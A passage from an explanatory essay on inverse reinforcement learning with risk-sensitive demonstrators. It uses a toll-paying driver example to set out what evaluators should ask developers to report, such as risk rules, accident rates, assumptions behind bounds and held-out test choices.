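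Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann. A learner that prefers simple explanations and infers the reward function and the model of behaviour together from the same data will always face degenerate solutions.

Choices at different odds provide some of the missing evidence. An evaluator can fit the risk-neutral model separately to the tolls the driver would pay at each level of risk. If she were risk-neutral, the estimated crash cost would be the same at every level. If she instead averages the worst 20% of outcomes, the estimate would be 200 at a 10% chance of a crash and 80 at a 50% chance.

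### What an evaluator should ask to see

A developer's report should state which rule the learner applies to outcomes and which it applies to reward functions, and give each rule's level α, weight on the mean and any baseline. It should also give accidents per thousand trips separately from the average return, since a learner can have a good average return and still have many accidents.

A developer who reports a bound on the loss should also state the assumptions behind it and how the bound changes under different ones. For the driver who paid the toll, a useful entry would be "0 if she is risk-neutral, 34 if she averages the worst fifth of outcomes." The developer should give similar figures for a few plausible values of β. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their own bound when its assumption fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it", and the same is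 true of a VaR bound.

The evaluator should also ask for some of the driver's choices that the developer didn't use to fit the model. At least one should have guaranteed outcomes, and others should involve odds that don't appear in the training data. Agreement on familiar roads is weak evidence, because a learner with the wrong crash cost can still pay the same tolls as the driver.

Finally, the report should list which features the demonstrations cover and which they don't, with the posterior's spread for each. For a feature such as red paving, it should show how the spread has changed since the last trials and which demonstrations changed it. If a single early-morning crossing removed the car's caution, the evaluator can ask for another trial at noon.
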